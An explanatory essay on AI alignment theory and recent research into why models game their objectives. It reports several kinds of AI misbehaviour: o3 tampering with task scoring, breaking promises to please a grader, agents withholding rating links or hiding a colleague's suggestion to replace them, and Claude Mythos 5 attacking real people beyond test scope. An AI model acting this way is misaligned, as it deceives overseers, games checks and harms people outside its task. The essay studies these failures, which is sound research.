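Nate Soares thinks choosing the objective is the smaller part of the problem. In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable…”* (2023), he writes that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing powerful cognition at any objective at all. His example is a machine that makes diamonds, an objective far simpler than human values. Training might make a machine care a little about diamonds in some situations. Soares wants to know how to make it pursue them cleanly and keep doing so after it reflects on its own aims.

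He expects the first powerful AIs to be made of loosely connected parts, with no single place that holds a goal. Their behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. He thinks a superintelligence would eventually settle on one goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal. If he is right, people might have no way to use even a perfect description of human values.

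The CoinRun agent gives this picture some support on a tiny scale. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the agent that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. But Soares explains his view in the essay without arguing for it. People's motives are also tangled, yet many people are reliable enough to trust with important jobs.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned by this definition if the assistant was trying to get what the person wanted. Knowing more about the person would make the assistant more useful but no better aligned.

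Under this definition, finding out what people want is largely the machine's job. Its defenders think that a well-meaning machine's mistakes are much less likely to be catastrophic. Critics reply that a machine could do great harm while trying to help, for example by offering new options so irresistible that they corrupt people's values. Christiano has also acknowledged that "trying" and "what the operator wants" are both imprecise.

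In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner argues that splitting alignment into outer and inner problems can make it harder than it needs to be. Under the common plan he criticises, developers first write an objective that a clever machine could safely optimise, then get the machine to care about exactly that objective. Turner thinks the first step may be harder than alignment itself, and that succeeding at the second would be a mistake. For example, a machine that cares how highly an evaluator rates its plans for making diamonds doesn't care about diamonds. It has a reason to look for any plan that would trick the evaluator into giving a higher rating, and Turner is 95 per cent confident that such plans will exist.

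Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever processes in its network led it to do so. The reward doesn't have to define a tidy room, and the robot doesn't have to care about the reward. He adds that people did not acquire their values by adopting a perfect objective.

If developers could use reward this way, they would avoid much of the trouble with Goodhart's law, since a machine that wanted diamonds would gain nothing by fooling an evaluator. But they would have to predict which goals a series of rewards will produce, and in CoinRun the obvious prediction was wrong. Turner has also argued that trained systems probably won't end up mainly pursuing reward, a claim researchers have since found a way to test.

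### Models that can say what the user wanted

The CoastRunners agent had no concept of what a race was for, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Language models can often tell when they are cheating. In June 2025 METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes interfered with the scoring of a task instead of doing the work. When the testers asked o3 whether one of its plans for doing this adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, it reliably thought that its actions were what the user wanted.

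METR then added instructions to one task. Telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR told o3 that the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

That prompt was contrived, as METR admits, so o3 may not have treated the stakes as real. The rate of cheating also depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could see exactly how the scoring worked. Still, METR knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though it paid people more for better scores.

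A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test, though it caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

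In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models did the same to a lesser extent.

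The targets in the replays were simulated, so a model that reached this conclusion had guessed right. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real. This looks more like motivated reasoning than ignorance. A less sinister explanation is that a model answers a direct question about harm more carefully than it checks its assumptions in the middle of a long task. Under either explanation, the model's knowledge did not stop the attack.

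Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models had noticed they were being tested. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 700 AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and the one that knew it was out of scope was not an exception.

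### Did training reward the cheating?

One explanation is that models cheat because training rewarded it. Developers now train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, such as programming tasks with automatic tests. If a model sometimes passes by cheating and the marking program doesn't detect it, training strengthens the cheating too.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for this effect in eight settings. In one, a customer service agent has to give customers a link for rating its performance, but can improve its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. In another, an email assistant can hide a colleague's suggestion that the user replace the assistant. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training,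 mainly reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

This training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 43 per cent in settings that had nothing to do with programming and by 301 per cent in programming settings. Programming problems were common in the models' training, so this pattern fits the idea that the models learned to cheat during training. But some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in a task to cheat, which could also explain the pattern. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see the training, and say they can't tell how much of the gaming came from rewarded exploits and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

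Of the leading models tested, Grok 4 gamed its tasks most often and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least, but every model did it at least some of the time in most of the settings. A low rate doesn't prove that a model cares about the user's intention, because the model may have recognised the test.

The researchers had more success with instructions than METR, whose instructions were more general. Forbidding the particular exploit reduced gaming in nearly every model, almost to zero in a sales task but by much less in the programming tasks. To forbid every exploit, someone would have to know them all, and would then already have a complete specification.

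Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 hard problems from large software projects and made sure they could not find the existing solutions. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui concludes that this is a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers. Persisting with a strategy that can't succeed looks like a habit. But Gui did not have access to the models' training, and looking for an existing answer is also a natural thing to try when stuck.

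Experimenters can see more when they train the models themselves. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play small grid games with two scores. The models received one score, and a hidden score measured what the designer wanted. Training on the visible score widened the gap between the two because the models settled on a strategy that earned some reward before they found a better one. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did the same.

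Most of these models were never told what the designer wanted, so they weren't knowingly going against it. Çağatan and Zhao tested one model that hadn't been trained for a boat-race game. When they told it to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Another model scored 48.42 without being told, because it guessed the goal better.

What a model learns from cheating depends on its instructions as well as its reward. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging work. When the training prompt said that cheating was allowed, the models still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less in other ways. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Similarly, people who bluff at poker don't usually conclude that they may lie to their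 friends, because the rules of poker permit bluffing.

The reward was equally faulty in both cases, so the difference must come from what the model learned about itself or its situation. This counts against blaming the reward alone. But the prompt also helps specify the model's objective, and permission to cheat makes the prompt agree with the reward. Inoculation prompting can therefore also be described as removing a contradiction from the specification. It is only a partial remedy, because models trained this way can still generalise badly.

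### Pleasing the grader

A model might also have learned a more general lesson, which is to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. Such a model will behave identically to one that aims to do what the user intended, as long as the grader rewards what the user intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They used documents because a model might disbelieve such statements in a prompt, or take them as a sign of a test. They then gave both copies a programming task that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

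They applied this method to o3 at two points during a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. It was more honest than before when it believed the grader would reward honesty, so it had not simply become more dishonest. The model also shifted towards the grader's preferences on trivial questions of coding style, although the size of the shift varied between tests.

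OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The study also doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. It may please graders as a means to something else, or only in tasks that resemble its training. Even so, the result is evidence against Turner's expectation that systems probably wouldn't end up pursuing reward. It also fits his warning, since a model that cares about evaluations will do the right thing only while the evaluation is right.

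This kind of failure is harder to correct than the one in CoinRun, where a designer can move the coin away from the end of the level. No training task can separate pleasing the grader from earning a high reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model predicts its grader correctly, training has nothing to penalise. Training against bad behaviour may then teach the model only that this grader disapproves of it.

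### Two explanations and how to test them

The evidence supports two accounts of why a model does something that it can say the user doesn't want.

On one account, the model has the right objective available but fails to pursue it. In METR's work, o3 could already state the user's intention, and repeating it changed little, so a better description would not have given the model new information. The same failure can happen even when every reward is correct, as it did in CoinRun, where no amount of work on describing human values would have made the agent look for the coin.

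On the other account, the developers specified the wrong thing, because o3's training rewarded something other than doing what the user intended. METR notes that its tests probably resemble the environments that train models to get high scores more than those that train them to follow instructions. A model that learned to get high scores by any means is doing what its training taught it, as the CoastRunners agent did. The remedy would be to repair the rewards. When a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, METR suggests fixing the flaw instead of punishing the model, because punishment may only teach it to cheat where nobody can detect it.

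The first account doesn't easily explain why gaming increased most in the kind of task that dominates training. Reward-seeking is hard to explain with the second account, because even a flawless grader could produce a model whose only goal is to satisfy graders. Both accounts could be true of the same model.

An experiment could separate them by training two copies of one model on the same tasks. Ordinary graders, with whatever loopholes they contain, would score one copy, and repaired graders that never reward cheating would score the other. Researchers would then give both copies new tasks in which cheating earns a higher score, after checking that each copy can recognize that the user would object to the cheating. They would also change the copies' beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did. The table shows what each result for the copy trained with repaired graders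 would suggest.

| What the copy with repaired graders does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rarely cheats, whatever it believes the grader rewards | Faulty rewards taught the other copy to cheat |
| Rarely cheats, unless it believes the grader rewards cheating | Correct rewards taught it to please the grader |
| Cheats about as often as the other copy | The cheating comes from something else, such as its earlier training or its general style of reasoning |

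Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that other people had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original model's behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preferences, and the cheating version's shifted 86. Training to cheat therefore seems to have made the model much more inclined to follow the grader. But the original model's 33-point shift doesn't by itself show whether faulty rewards in its training caused it.

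The copy with repaired graders would be harder to produce, because a developer can't be sure of finding every loophole. Researchers could start with formal proofs, where a sound checker leaves little room for cheating, and then test the model on programming. They would also have to keep the model from recognising the test. Højmark and colleagues saw one model side with the user on the grounds that graders would reward this.
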